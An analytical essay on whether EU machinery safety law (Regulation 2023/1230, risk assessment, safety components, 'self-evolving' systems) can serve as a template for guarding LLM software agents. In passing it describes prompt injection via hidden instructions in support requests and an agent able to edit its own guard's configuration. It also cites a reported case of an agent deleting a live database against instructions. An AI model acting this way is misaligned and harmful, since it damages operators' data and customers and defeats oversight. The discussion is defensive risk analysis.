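# Machinery safety regulation as a template for guarding autonomous software agents

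## Machinery safety law and software agents: the basics

Machinery safety law sets the conditions under which a company may sell or start up a machine that could hurt someone. In the European Union, the duties fall mainly on the maker. Before a press, a saw or an industrial robot goes on sale, its maker must work out how it could injure people, remove those dangers through design where possible, protect people from the ones that remain, and keep evidence of having done so. The newest version of these rules is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), available on EUR-Lex. Unlike its predecessor, this Machinery Regulation has provisions for machines whose behaviour changes through learning.

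A software agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on computer systems through tools, accounts or code. It has no moving parts, but it can destroy records or expose secrets because companies give it the permissions to do so. Machinery law contains much of what engineers and legislators have learned from long experience with equipment that keeps running without a person at the controls. Whether that law can serve as a template for guarding software agents depends on how much of it rests on machines having moving parts.

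The rules now in force come from Directive 2006/42/EC, which each member state implements through its own national law. On 20 January 2027, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 will replace the Directive and apply directly throughout the Union. The amendments of July 2026 did not change that date, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from EUROGIP, a French observatory of occupational risks. The range of products covered hardly changes. In *Machinery*, Belingard and Boy (2023) compare the two texts line by line and mark the opening of the scope article as reworded but equivalent.

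### From essential requirements to market surveillance

The Regulation follows a pattern that the Union also uses for toys, lifts and many other products. A robot arm that loads a press can serve as an example. The arm lifts flat steel blanks from a stack, places them one at a time between the tools of the press, and draws back before the press closes. An engineering firm buys the arm and the press, joins and programs them, and sells the finished cell to a factory. Legally, the firm is the manufacturer of the cell, as the factory would be if it had built the cell for its own use.

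The maker's first obligation is to meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Regulation. Most of them state a result and leave the method open. For example, the machine must not start unexpectedly, and nothing it holds may fall or fly off. A requirement applies only if the machine has the corresponding hazard, but the general principles of safe design and the duties to mark the machine and supply instructions always apply. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the maker must come as close to it as possible.

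Essential requirements such as "shall not start unexpectedly" are too general to tell an engineer how to wire a control cabinet. The detail comes from harmonised standards, technical documents that the European standards organisations draft at the request of the European Commission. Once a standard's reference has appeared in the EU's Official Journal, a machine that follows the standard is presumed to meet the essential requirements it covers. A maker may generally use a different solution, but must then show, without this presumption, that it meets the requirement. If the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something other than what the Commission asked for, and no suitable standard is expected, the Commission may write "common specifications" with the same legal effect.

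The next step is conformity assessment, in which the manufacturer shows that the machine meets the essential requirements. It assembles a technical file on the cell and, for most kinds of machine, does the assessment itself. Annex I of the Regulation lists the exceptions, which include certain machine-learning safety systems. For these, a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated, may have to take part.

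The firm then draws up an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the machine's compliance. It affixes the CE marking before the cell goes on the market. The marking is the maker's own statement that the product conforms, not an official approval. If a notified body took part in certain of the procedures, its number follows the letters. The firm must keep the technical file available to the authorities for at least ten years. The file can include source code or programming logic, which an authority may obtain on a reasoned request if it needs the code to check compliance.

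Industry associations object in a joint statement, FEM's *Machinery sector only industry excluded from transition period in Omnibus IV*, that draft amendments would make digital declarations compulsory from January 2027, without the two years that other sectors get to adapt. Parliament approved the Omnibus IV package in November 2026, but the Council had not yet formally approved it as of 26 November, according to První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026).

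So the cell can reach the factory floor without any public official having looked at it. National market surveillance authorities act afterwards. An authority with sufficient reason to believe that the cell endangers people evaluates it against all the relevant requirements and, if it finds a breach, orders the firm to correct it within a reasonable period. If the firm does not, the authority has the product withdrawn from the supply chain or recalled from users, or it prohibits or restricts sales. It also informs the public, the Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified if nobody objects within three months; if a member state objects, the Commission decides. If a machine meets every essential requirement but still presents a risk, the authority can require the maker to remove the risk or take the machine back.

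In return for complying, makers get access to the whole Union market. No member state may keep out a compliant machine for reasons the Regulation already covers.

### Hazard, risk and protection on the robot arm

Annex III begins with definitions, some narrower than ordinary usage. In the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, a hazard is "a potential source of injury or damage to health". The press cell has several hazards, even when the building is empty, because the arm could strike a person, the press could crush a hand, and a blank could slip from the gripper and cut someone.

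Risk combines how likely a hazardous situation is to injure someone or damage their health with how severe that harm would be. The closing press is always the same hazard, but it poses a much greater risk to an operator who reaches in every hour to clear a jam than to a technician who opens it once a year with the power off. A maker can therefore reduce risk by making an injury less likely or less severe, and a slower or weaker arm may do some of both.

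The danger zone is any space in or around the machine where a person is subject to a risk to health or safety. On this cell, it includes the space the arm can swing through, the gap between the tools of the press, and the area beyond them that a dropped blank might reach. A person who is only partly inside the zone counts as exposed, even if they have only put a hand through an opening.

The firm puts up a fence to keep people out of that zone. The fence is a guard, which the Regulation defines as a part of the machine that provides protection by means of a physical barrier. Someone has to replenish the stack of blanks, so the fence has an opening. The firm fits a light curtain across it, a row of beams that detects anybody reaching through. The light curtain is a protective device, meaning a device other than a guard that reduces the risk, either alone or together with a guard.

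When someone breaks the beam of a light curtain, the system must register the break, pass on the signal and stop the robot arm. That whole sequence performs a safety function, which the law defines as a function that serves to fulfil a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. A failed stopping function can be harder to notice than a missing fence panel, because the arm keeps loading the press normally and the fault may not show until someone reaches in.

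That definition does not require the function to run on a particular kind of hardware. The Regulation's indicative list of safety components includes software that ensures safety functions, along with emergency stop devices and two-hand controls.

### An agent that maintains servers

An online shop might use a software agent to look after its few dozen servers. The agent is built around a language model. A program gives the model its task and the latest server alerts. The model produces a command, the program runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to produce the next command. This repeats until the task is complete or someone stops it. In a normal week, the agent restarts crashed services, installs updates, clears space on full disks and writes to staff and customers about outages.

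The agent can do this work because it has system access, which means the permissions, credentials and network connections that let it change things outside itself. It has shell access, so it can issue the text commands a human administrator uses to control a server. Its database credentials let it read and alter customer records, and it has an email account on the company's domain.

With that access, the agent could do at least three kinds of harm. It could delete a database, for instance if an administrator asks for more disk space and the agent mistakes the live customer records for an old copy. It could leak customer data by pasting database rows into a log or a message that outsiders can read. It could also send fraudulent mail. If an outsider hides instructions in a support request and the model acts on them, customers could receive a request from the company's real address to pay into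 a new bank account. The agent's credentials permit every command in these cases, so none of them would appear in a log of rejected commands.

European legislation has begun to mention agentic AI by name. A July 2026 regulation, available on EUR-Lex, amends both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It lists the codes that assessment bodies use to specify which AI systems they are applying to assess, and the list includes "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies.

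### Why the Machinery Regulation does not cover the agent

The basic definition of machinery is an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined for a specific application and fitted with, or intended to be fitted with, a drive system other than direct human or animal effort. Several variants extend this definition but still require a moving part. They cover machines that lack only their connection to the site or to power, machines for mounting on a vehicle or in a building, groups of machines that work as an integral whole, such as a press cell, and lifting gear that a person works by hand. A machine that is complete except for the upload of its software also counts as machinery, but software without a machine fits none of the variants.

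The category of partly completed machinery does not cover software agents either, because it too is limited to assemblies. These assemblies cannot yet perform a specific application, and their only purpose is to become part of a machine. A typical example is a robot arm that its maker sells without a gripper or a task.

The Regulation excludes information technology equipment to the extent that it falls under the EU's directives on low-voltage electrical products or radio equipment. This exclusion applies to servers covered by those directives, even though they have moving parts, such as fans and, in some cases, spinning disks, and the agent controls them.

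The Regulation also covers "related products", which need not have a moving part. Most are physical articles, such as lifting chains and ropes, but safety components may be digital. To qualify as a safety component, software must be a component of a product within the Regulation's scope and be intended to fulfil a safety function. It must also be placed on the market independently, its failure must endanger people, and the product must be able to work without it or with an ordinary component in its place. A separately sold program that monitors the press cell through a camera and halts the arm when a person approaches could meet all of these conditions. The server-maintenance agent does not meet the first condition, because it is not a component of any product in scope.

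The July 2026 amendment does not change this boundary. It obliges the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III, to apply by 2 August 2028, but only for systems that are covered products or safety components in them. According to EUROGIP, the amendment aims to reorganise manufacturers' obligations, making the machinery rules the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

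The Regulation also addresses different harms from those a software agent typically causes. Its stated purpose is to protect people's health and safety and, "where appropriate", property and domestic animals, as well as the environment where applicable. Even if a company's customer database counts as property, the Regulation defines hazard and risk only in terms of injury and damage to health, and the maker uses those definitions in the risk assessment that determines which requirements apply. Deleting a shop's database costs money, a data leak invades privacy, and a fraudulent invoice can empty somebody's account. Deleting or leaking hospital records could indirectly lead to bodily harm, but the Regulation would still not apply because no machine is involved.

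If the company also connected the agent to the controller of a press cell, the legal duties of the cell's maker would affect what the agent could do to the cell. The maker must design the cell so that a remote device communicating with it does not lead to a hazardous situation, and must protect safety-critical software against accidental or intentional corruption. These duties concern only the cell, so they would not cover the agent's access to the database or the mail account.

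Other EU laws do cover some software agents. The scope of the Machinery Regulation determines only whether that law applies, and its methods of protection may work well outside the field for which legislators wrote them. Applying them to software agents requires working out which parts of the regime depend on moving parts. The concept of risk seems to carry over easily, because probability and severity apply to a lost database as well as to a crushed hand once "hazard" means a potential source of any kind of harm. A software maker can also sign a declaration and keep a technical file. The danger zone is harder to carry over. A firm knows where to fence a robot arm because the arm's length and the position of its base limit its reach. A software agent's reach depends on its credentials, and an administrator can extend it to another hundred servers by editing one line in a permissions file.

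## Which machine-learning systems machinery law singles out

The Machinery Regulation has no separate chapter on artificial intelligence. A machine usually goes through the same conformity assessment as any other, even if its maker uses machine learning to plan a robot's movements or predict when a bearing will wear out. The exceptions are in Annex I, which lists the products that need a special assessment procedure. For products in Part A, the maker must always bring in a notified body. For products in Part B, a maker who follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements can do the assessment alone.

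Part A has six entries. Points 1 to 4 cover mechanical products, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-powered nail guns. Points 5 and 6 cover systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour, use machine learning and ensure a safety function. The Regulation defines a safety function but not machine learning or self-evolving behaviour.

### Sold separately or built in

Point 5 covers safety components, and point 6 covers systems embedded in a machine. The difference lies in how the system is sold, not in its technology. Suppose a sensor company trains a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted on example data, to recognise people in camera images. It sells the camera and software as a unit that stops a robot when somebody comes near. Because the company places the unit on the market independently, the unit is a safety component, and point 5 applies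 if its behaviour counts as self-evolving.

The engineering firm that builds the press cell might instead train such a network itself and sell it only as part of the cell. Because the network is then not a separate product, it is not a safety component in the legal sense. Point 6 covers this case "in respect only of those systems", so the notified body examines only the detector, and the firm checks the gripper and the fence itself.

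Building in-house does affect how conventional equipment is assessed. Part B lists protective devices that detect people, but only as products in their own right. A firm that makes a light curtain for its own cell has not put such a product on the market, so it assesses the curtain along with the rest of the cell. The reasoning for learning systems is in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. According to recital 54, in the text that the Council of the EU circulated in April 2023, a third party should assess a self-evolving safety system whether or not its maker sells it separately. A machine does not need new certification merely because it contains a separately sold component that a third party has already assessed.

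Both points depend on the definition of a safety function, which is a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure would increase the risk. The program that moves the robot arm meets only the second requirement. A badly written motion program can make injuries more likely, but the program's purpose is to load the press.

The AI Act defines "safety component" more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does. Gorenflos López (2025) quotes both definitions in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a set of slides from the German machine builders' association VDMA. Under the AI Act's, a component also qualifies if its failure endangers people's health and safety or property, even if it performs no safety function. A learned motion program could qualify this way. The difference has mattered less for machinery since July 2026, when, as EUROGIP explains, the amending regulation moved the Machinery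 Regulation to the section of the AI Act's annex for sectors that follow their own rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, worry that narrowing "safety component" any further could leave out critical systems such as AI-supported braking on a forklift.

### Why these systems are in Part A

Article 6 sets out how the Commission decides whether a category belongs on the list. The Commission first assesses how serious the category's inherent risk is. It considers how severe and how reversible the harm would be, how many people it could affect, how often and how long they are exposed, and whether they could avoid it. For safety components, it also considers how likely a failure is to have serious consequences. The evidence includes known accidents, "close calls", defects found by market surveillance authorities, and at least four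 years of accident data.

A category with a serious inherent risk goes into Part A if it meets at least one of four further conditions, and otherwise into Part B:

- No harmonised standards or common specifications cover the relevant essential requirements.
- Similar serious accidents keep happening because of risks that remain after the maker has taken protective measures.
- Makers repeatedly misapply the standards, and market surveillance has not led to major improvements within a reasonable period.
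- There is "a degree of uncertainty in the existing risk assessment methods" for a new kind of machinery or technology.

Parliament and the Council wrote points 5 and 6 into the Regulation themselves, so these entries did not have to pass the Commission's test. The test's condition on uncertain methods still fits them best. Two of the other conditions require a history of accidents or of misapplied standards, and learning safety systems had little of either in 2023.

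Recital 54 explains that the old Directive listed products for the risk in their use or for their critical protective function. Self-evolving safety systems are on the new list because of how they work. According to the recital, their "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" might considerably increase both the probability and the severity of harm.

Existing methods work poorly for such systems because safety engineers have traditionally treated hardware faults as random and software faults as systematic. A relay may stick at any time, and its maker can estimate how often. A programming error is present from the start and recurs whenever the same conditions recur, so engineers look for it by reviewing and testing the code. Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021) argue in *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* that this division no longer holds for most machine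 learning. They wrote the paper for Germany's Commission for Occupational Health and Safety and Standardization (KAN) and Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA) when the Regulation was still a draft. A control system that keeps learning can fail even if its code is correct, because it has learned a strategy its developers did not want. The training data also cover only some of the inputs a system may meet, so nobody can reliably exclude a wrong decision on the rest. Developers of the more complex systems often could not explain a decision satisfactorily even afterwards.

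The listing need not be permanent, because the Commission can move a category from Part A to Part B. If standards and accepted assessment methods for learned safety systems appear, the best reasons for keeping those systems in Part A will no longer apply.

### The dispute over "self-evolving"

Most machine-learning models in machines do not learn while they work. A developer trains the model and fixes its parameters before installing it. If "self-evolving" covers only systems that keep learning in use, points 5 and 6 apply to a handful of unusual products. If it also covers models with fixed parameters, those points apply to much of what a maker would want to build, including most camera systems that recognise people.

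The narrow reading has good support in the wording. Recital 55 excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". Zoder (2026) relies on this recital in *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung EU 2023/1230* to conclude that fully trained AI falls outside points 5 and 6. Zoder is a consultant to the Austrian metal technology industry's association and represented Austria in the drafting of the 2006 Directive.

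Annex III also supports Zoder's conclusion. It requires the maker's risk assessment to include hazards that may arise during the product's life from an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour, which suggests that the evolution happens after sale. The term "self-evolving" would also be redundant if it applied to every trained model, because the drafters could have written only "machine learning".

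But recital 55 joins two descriptions with "and", and a frozen neural network clearly fits only the first, because it can no longer learn. Whether it was "programmed" to execute certain functions is open to argument, since its developers supplied examples and an optimisation procedure, and training produced the rules for telling a person from a pallet. Gorenflos López puts the recital's wording at one end of a scale and, at the other, software that can learn and evolve and whose functions nobody has finitely defined. According to the slides, many gradations are conceivable in between, and the Commission's guide will "maybe" settle the matter.

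A Commission official took the broader view at a February 2024 webinar for the committees that write machinery standards. CEN, one of the European standards organisations, published the written answers in *Gap-analysis of harmonised standards for machinery against the new Machinery Regulation* (2024). A participant had suggested that "self-evolving" meant, for example, further learning during operation, and that AI without this feature faced no special requirements. The official answered that the name was unimportant and that predictability mattered. "If it cannot be predicted how a system will react", the system should be considered self-evolving, though this is relevant only for safety functions. According to another answer, the word "partially" sets no threshold, and the legislators added it so that a maker could not escape the category by leaving a tiny adjustment to be done by hand.

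Predictability is a difficult test to apply. A frozen network always gives the same answer for exactly the same image, so in one sense it is perfectly predictable. DGUV Forum (2025), a magazine of the German statutory accident insurers, describes AI systems as deterministic at their core, but adds that people often perceive them as non-deterministic because a minute change in the conditions can greatly affect the decision. An engineer may know what the detector does with ten thousand test images and still not know what it will do with the next one, in which the operator is kneeling and half hidden by a stack of blanks. The official presumably meant this practical kind of predictability. One participant objected that if "self-evolving" was really about predictability, the law should use that word, and that its meaning might depend on how much the person predicting knows.

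Certifiers go further than the official did. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* gives a working definition that covers any software that uses machine learning and operates on generalisations from data, whether it is trained before or during operation. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, likewise includes pre-trained neural networks and "frozen" models. It argues that a model's ability to respond to new patterns is a kind of evolved behaviour, which develops in training and appears in operation, and that this behaviour creates the risk whether or not learning continues. This reading matches the concern with opacity and data dependency in recital 54 but gives little weight to the word "self-evolving".

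The Danish Technological Institute and Intertek would both gain from a wide category. The institute's certification body is a notified body, which the institute advertises as one of the few in Europe approved to examine such systems. Intertek sells compliance services and an AI assurance programme. Machine builders benefit from the narrow reading because it spares them an outside examination.

An example from Mattiuzzo and colleagues shows that a system can learn from data and still be predictable. A die-casting plant shuts down when pressure or temperature leaves the safe range. A decision tree, a learned model made of a series of yes-or-no questions, monitors the sensors, network and hardware for faults and triggers a safe stop when it finds one. Its developers finished training it before installation, and an engineer can read and check its questions. This detector is self-evolving under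 the Danish definition, because it generalises from data, but probably not under the official's test, because an expert can work out how it will react.

The KAN and BAuA article sorts systems by whether engineers can assess them with proven methods, and it does not interpret "self-evolving". It accepts the decision tree and warns that even a model that has stopped learning may be hard to verify. This gives some support to the official's approach and rather less to a rule that catches every trained model.

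Another German body, the accident insurers' testing and certification organisation DGUV Test, does treat continued learning as a separate problem. Its *Allgemeine Grundsätze für die sicherheitstechnische Bewertung von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI)* (2021) points out that a system which changes in operation would also need to be verified continually in operation. It therefore requires that such systems have no dangerous influence on safety functions. Given the technology of the time, DGUV Test considered AI no substitute for conventional safeguards, even if the model didn't change in operation.

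A court could reasonably adopt either reading. The narrow reading seems to fit the wording better, but the official's reading better fits the purpose given in recital 54, because a frozen network can be just as opaque as one that keeps learning.

### Who will settle it

At the webinar, the official said that the consultants who check draft harmonised standards for the Commission would be the first to decide. National market surveillance authorities would then take the legal decision, for example when they find a machine whose maker used the wrong assessment procedure. If the authorities disagree, the question would go to the Court of Justice of the EU. One participant wrote that there was a lot of confusion on the market and asked for an official interpretation soon.

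More than two and a half years later, makers are still waiting for the Commission's guidance on AI safety functions. A subgroup for functional safety is responsible for that part of the Commission's guide to the Regulation. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account by an Austrian-German software firm, the Commission had provisionally published four chapters by 11 November 2026. One covers protection against corruption and control systems, and the others cover seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The machinery expert group decided in April that the guide should concentrate on cybersecurity and AI, but by October the drafting group had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions. The Commission expected to publish the complete guide, which will not bind courts, by the end of the year.

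A company that wants to sell a person detector with a frozen model in January 2027 must therefore decide for itself how to interpret the rules. Going to a notified body takes time and money, and may turn out to have been unnecessary. If the company doesn't go to one, an authority may later treat the product as wrongly assessed. In June 2026, Zoder reported efforts to postpone the assessment procedures for points 5 and 6 by at least 24 months because guidance and testing bodies were lacking.

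### Three systems on the press cell

The two readings give different answers for only one of three systems that the engineering firm might add to its cell.

| System | If only learning in use counts | If unpredictable reactions count |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen neural network that detects people near the press and stops the arm | Outside points 5 and 6; in Part B if sold separately | Part A |
| The same detector, updating itself in use | Part A | Part A |
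| Learned path planner behind a conventional safety scanner | Outside points 5 and 6 | Outside points 5 and 6 |

The frozen detector performs a safety function under any interpretation, because the arm may hit someone if the detector fails. Only the meaning of "self-evolving" is in doubt. Even under the narrow reading, the detector gets special treatment if the firm buys it as a separate product, because Part B includes devices designed to detect people, as well as logic units that ensure safety functions. As an example of what it examines, the Danish Technological Institute gives an almost identical system, a camera that detects people in work zones around robots.

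The updating detector falls into Part A under either reading, but it could still be unlawful. Annex III also limits how a machine may change its own settings and rules, and a detector that could start missing people as it learns would fail that requirement.

The path planner is a learned model that chooses the arm's route from the stack to the press. A conventional laser scanner monitors the floor around the cell and stops the arm when anything enters a fixed zone. The planner may be opaque, unpredictable and continually learning, but it does not ensure a safety function, so neither point applies. The planner is still subject to the Regulation. If its behaviour is self-evolving and the cell operates with some autonomy, Annex III requires the control system to keep the arm within its defined task and movement space.

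This result depends on the scanner providing all the protection. Mattiuzzo and colleagues describe a driverless transport vehicle that improves its own navigation by machine learning. In one version, protective sensors and a conventionally programmed speed control prevent collisions, and they find this design acceptable under certain conditions. In the other, machine learning also optimises the speed control, and they consider this version incompatible with the Directive. It doesn't necessarily create a new hazard, but the learned part now controls how fast the vehicle is moving when someone steps in front of it, and nobody can assess that risk by proven methods. The press cell would have the same problem if the firm let the planner set the arm's speed near people while the scanner's zone was based on a fixed maximum speed.

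A planner can also make the safeguards operate more often, even if it performs no safety function itself. In another example from the same article, a laser cutting machine tries one learned method after another until it has pressed a finished part out of the metal sheet. Guards keep people away, but someone has to go in when a part stays stuck. If the learned methods caused more blockages, people would have to enter more often, and the guards would operate more often than the risk assessment had assumed. The maker has to set a limit for this in advance, and the learned methods must stay within it.

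Warning systems are harder to classify. The KAN and BAuA article describes a large machine tool with complete conventional protection. The manufacturer adds a learning system that sounds an alarm when someone enters the danger zone. The article treats the alarm as a supplement because the existing safeguards are already adequate. DGUV Test holds that AI assistance systems cannot count as safety functions. Under the Regulation's definition, it is less certain whether the alarm is a safety function, because operators may come to rely on it, and its failure could then increase the risk. The article expressly does not consider effects on operator behaviour.

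### The agent and the model that checks it

Points 5 and 6 therefore cover only learning systems that do the guarding, not those that other equipment guards, however capable or unpredictable. The agent that maintains the online shop's servers corresponds to the robot arm with its learned planner. It restarts services and clears disks, and although it can do great damage, it has no protective function.

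Suppose the shop adds a second model that checks each command before the program runs it and blocks any that would delete live customer records. This vetting model corresponds to the safety component, or to an embedded safety system if the shop builds it in-house. Its failure would increase the risk to the records. The dispute over "self-evolving" would apply here too. If its parameters were frozen, the vetting model would fall outside the special category on the narrow reading but inside it on the official's reading, because a slightly different wording of the same command might change its decision. A database account without permission to delete tables would be closer to the conventional scanner, since it involves no learning.

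The shop could also instruct the agent never to delete live data. The same model would then do the work and act as the safeguard, much as in the vehicle with the learned speed control, so an examiner would have to assess the whole agent to assess the safeguard.

Separating the guard from the agent lets an examiner concentrate on a small part with a narrow task while developers change the agent as often as they like. This works well on the press cell because a simple scanner can recognise the dangerous situation without knowing why the arm is moving or what the person wants. A vetting model, however, often has to judge what a command means, for instance whether a directory with an old date in its name is a forgotten copy or the database the shop is using today. Fixed permissions can rule out some commands entirely, but the agent needs others for its ordinary work. For those, the guard may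 also have to be a learned model, with the same opacity that led legislators to list such systems.

The agent must also be unable to alter the guard. DGUV Test requires the safety-related parts of a control system to keep priority over the rest, including the AI, and to be protected from manipulation by outsiders and by the AI. A path planner that only sends target positions to a motor controller cannot reprogram the scanner, but an agent with shell access might be able to edit the vetting model's configuration file unless the administrator runs that model on a separate machine under an account the agent cannot use.

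## Risk assessment: limits, intended use and foreseeable misuse

Before the engineering firm can choose a guard for the press cell, it has to know what the guard must prevent. Annex III therefore makes the manufacturer start with a risk assessment. In Part B of the annex, the European Union sets out five steps. The manufacturer must:

1. determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse;
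2. identify the hazards the machine may generate and the situations in which they could hurt someone;
3. estimate each risk from the severity of the possible harm and its probability;
4. evaluate whether the risk needs reducing;
5. eliminate the hazard or reduce the risk, by design first, then by safeguards, then by informing users.

The manufacturer repeats the steps because a protective measure can create a new hazard. A fence keeps passers-by away from the robot arm, but a technician may be inside the fence, behind the press, when a colleague closes the gate and restarts the cell. The manufacturer therefore has to go back to step 2 with the fence in place.

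### Use, misuse and attack

Intended use means use in accordance with the maker's instructions, so the maker largely decides it by writing the manual. The manual might state that trained staff use the cell to load flat steel blanks up to a certain size and weight. The law also requires the assessment to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, since otherwise a maker could shrink its duties by writing a narrow manual. Such misuse is use outside the instructions that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". An operator with a production target will sooner or later reach for a stuck blank without stopping the cell, and someone will load blanks that are slightly too heavy. The maker must design the cell to prevent such use if it would create a risk. The manual must also warn against kinds of misuse that experience has shown might occur.

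The definition of foreseeable misuse covers only what people do. A software error that sends the arm the wrong way is a malfunction, which the firm considers when it identifies hazards. Sabotage falls under another requirement of Annex III, that control systems withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the circumstances and risks call for it.

The same distinctions are useful for the agent that maintains the online shop's servers. An administrator misuses the agent by giving it the main database password to get past an error message, while an outsider attacks it by hiding instructions in a support request. If the agent mistakes the live customer records for an old copy, it has malfunctioned, even though every command ran correctly.

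### What ISO 12100 adds

The five steps take up less than a page of the Regulation. The working method is in ISO 12100, the general international standard on machine safety, whose 2010 edition is still in force. Under the standard, a machine's limits include space and time as well as use, so the firm records how far the arm can reach, how much room people need around it, and how long the gripper lasts. The designer identifies hazards by going through every task in every phase of the machine's life, from installation to scrapping, and considering faults as well as normal running. An annex lists examples to check against. To estimate the risk, the designer breaks the probability of harm into people's exposure to the hazard, the chance of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The standard gives no numerical threshold for an acceptable risk.

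Two drafts of the revised standard have failed, the second at the end of 2025. DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026) gives 14 September 2026 as the end of the German public enquiry on a third draft. Voting on that draft closed the next day, according to Certifico (2026), an Italian technical publisher. Certifico warns that the Regulation could start to apply without a general reference standard, because the 2010 edition is not harmonised under it and does not cover all its requirements. Any gap may be temporary. IBF Solutions reports that the Commission is preparing a first list of harmonised standards, due before the end of 2026, which should include most of those cited under the old Directive.

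IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised* describes the third draft as essentially editorial. Under the draft, designers would have to consider restrictions on the use of AI when they set the limits of use, and include "unintended self-developing behaviour" among the machine's possible states. The draft refers them to ISO/TR 22100-5, a technical report on machine learning, for details. It treats a cybersecurity breach as a trigger for hazardous events, not as a new hazard. It also adds a note that the method works for damage to property. According to ISO's summary, the 2010 edition does not deal with such damage, so it leaves out the harms that matter most for the server agent.

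The draft's treatment of step 4 has caused a dispute. The Regulation requires makers to eliminate hazards or, where they cannot, to minimise all relevant risks. The draft introduces "tolerable risk", a level of risk that people accept in a given context and that at least meets the legal requirements. In *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), a set of slides from April, France objects that the draft's flow chart lets makers use this concept to bypass the required risk reduction. Makers might then accept risks they could have reduced. The third draft kept the flow chart unchanged, although France had said it would vote against any draft that made no progress on this.

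### Machines that change or work together

The duty to assess how a self-evolving machine is intended to evolve covers the hazards that the maker can foresee at the time of sale. For example, the learned path planner in the press cell may gradually find shorter routes. The firm intends this, so it must consider whether technicians who have learned where the arm usually goes will later stand in its way. The clause does not mention unintended evolution, but the draft of ISO 12100 would.

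The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on machinery products* (2021) listed, among its reasons for revising the Machinery Directive, concern about whether makers could carry out a full risk assessment of machine-learning applications before sale.

The assessment must also cover interactions between machines that the maker arranges and controls to work as a whole. The arm and the press may each be safe alone, but together they can trap a hand between the blank and the press frame. This clause does not cover a passing forklift that isn't part of the same system. Software agents often interact with software that is similarly outside their system. The shop can assess how its agent works with its own backup program, but it didn't arrange the customer's agent that writes to the support address.

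### Working through the two examples

For the press cell, the first round of the assessment, before any safeguards, might produce these entries.

| Hazard | Triggering situation | Severity | Likelihood | Possibility of avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing press | Operator reaches in to clear a jam | Crushed hand, permanent | High; jams occur about hourly | Almost none once the press closes |
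| Moving arm | Technician stands beside it to teach a new position | Broken bones or death | Moderate; a weekly task | Fair at low speed, poor at full speed |
| Falling blank | Gripper loses its hold in mid-swing | Deep cut | Low; supplier has failure data | Poor |

These entries involve judgement, but the firm can inform that judgement by counting jams on similar cells, timing how long operators spend within reach, and asking the gripper's supplier how often the seals fail.

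For the agent, the shop would first write down the limits. The intended use is to restart services, install updates, clear disks and report outages. The space limits become a list of servers, one database account and one mailbox, and the time limits become the expiry dates of the credentials and the model version. Foreseeable misuse includes approving commands without reading them. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that too many confirmation requests lead to habituation and fatigue, and that many developers let coding agents act with little oversight.

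| Hazard | Triggering situation | Severity | Likelihood | Possibility of avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | Agent installs it on every server | Hours without sales | Rough estimate from past updates | Good if staff can restore the old version |
| Deletion of live records | Agent mistakes them for an old copy | Permanent loss, or downtime if a backup works | **Guess** | Good only if the agent cannot reach the backup |
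| Leak of customer data | Agent pastes database rows into a support reply | Up to every customer in the table | **Guess** | Almost none once the reply is sent |
| Fraudulent mail | Support request contains hidden instructions | **Guess**; depends on how many customers pay | **Guess**; depends on attackers | **Guess**; some customers may notice |

The shop can work out much of the severity column from its own records. It can also count exposure, such as how many clean-up jobs the agent runs each week. But it does not know how often the agent will choose the wrong directory.

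Incident reports show that such a mistake is realistic. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 disclosed events, including a July 2025 case in which a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live production database after repeated instructions not to change anything. Of the 92 records with no attacker, 87 involved real harm. As Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, the registry cannot supply a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. Its sources also contain too little on reversibility and financial loss to help much with the other columns.

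Tests do not fill the gap either. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) separates the chance that an agent attempts something outside its permitted scope from the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. The shop has some control over the second, since it sets the permissions. To estimate how risk builds up over repeated attempts, a test would have to record both, along with when the agent stopped or finished. Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations and found none that reported everything needed.

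*AgentS4D* (2026) reports a typical test, in which researchers planted a risk in 6,560 runs of workspace agents and recorded whether the agent behaved unsafely. The planted risks' success rate ranged from 62% for those that entered through a connected tool service to 92% for those that came from the agent's long-term memory. These rates apply only once a risk is present, and the shop doesn't know how many of its support requests contain hidden instructions. Another result is relevant to the last column of the table. In 97% of the unsafe runs, the agent also completed its original task, so an administrator who checks only that the disk has free space again may not notice the damage.

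### Published hazard analyses of agents

Most of the 2025 and 2026 hazard analyses of language-model agents use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-risk industries. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, maps who or what controls each part of the system, and examines each control action. An action can be unsafe if the controller omits it, takes it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. For example, the server agent might fail to clear a full disk, delete live data, delete files before the backup has finished, or stop a deletion halfway.

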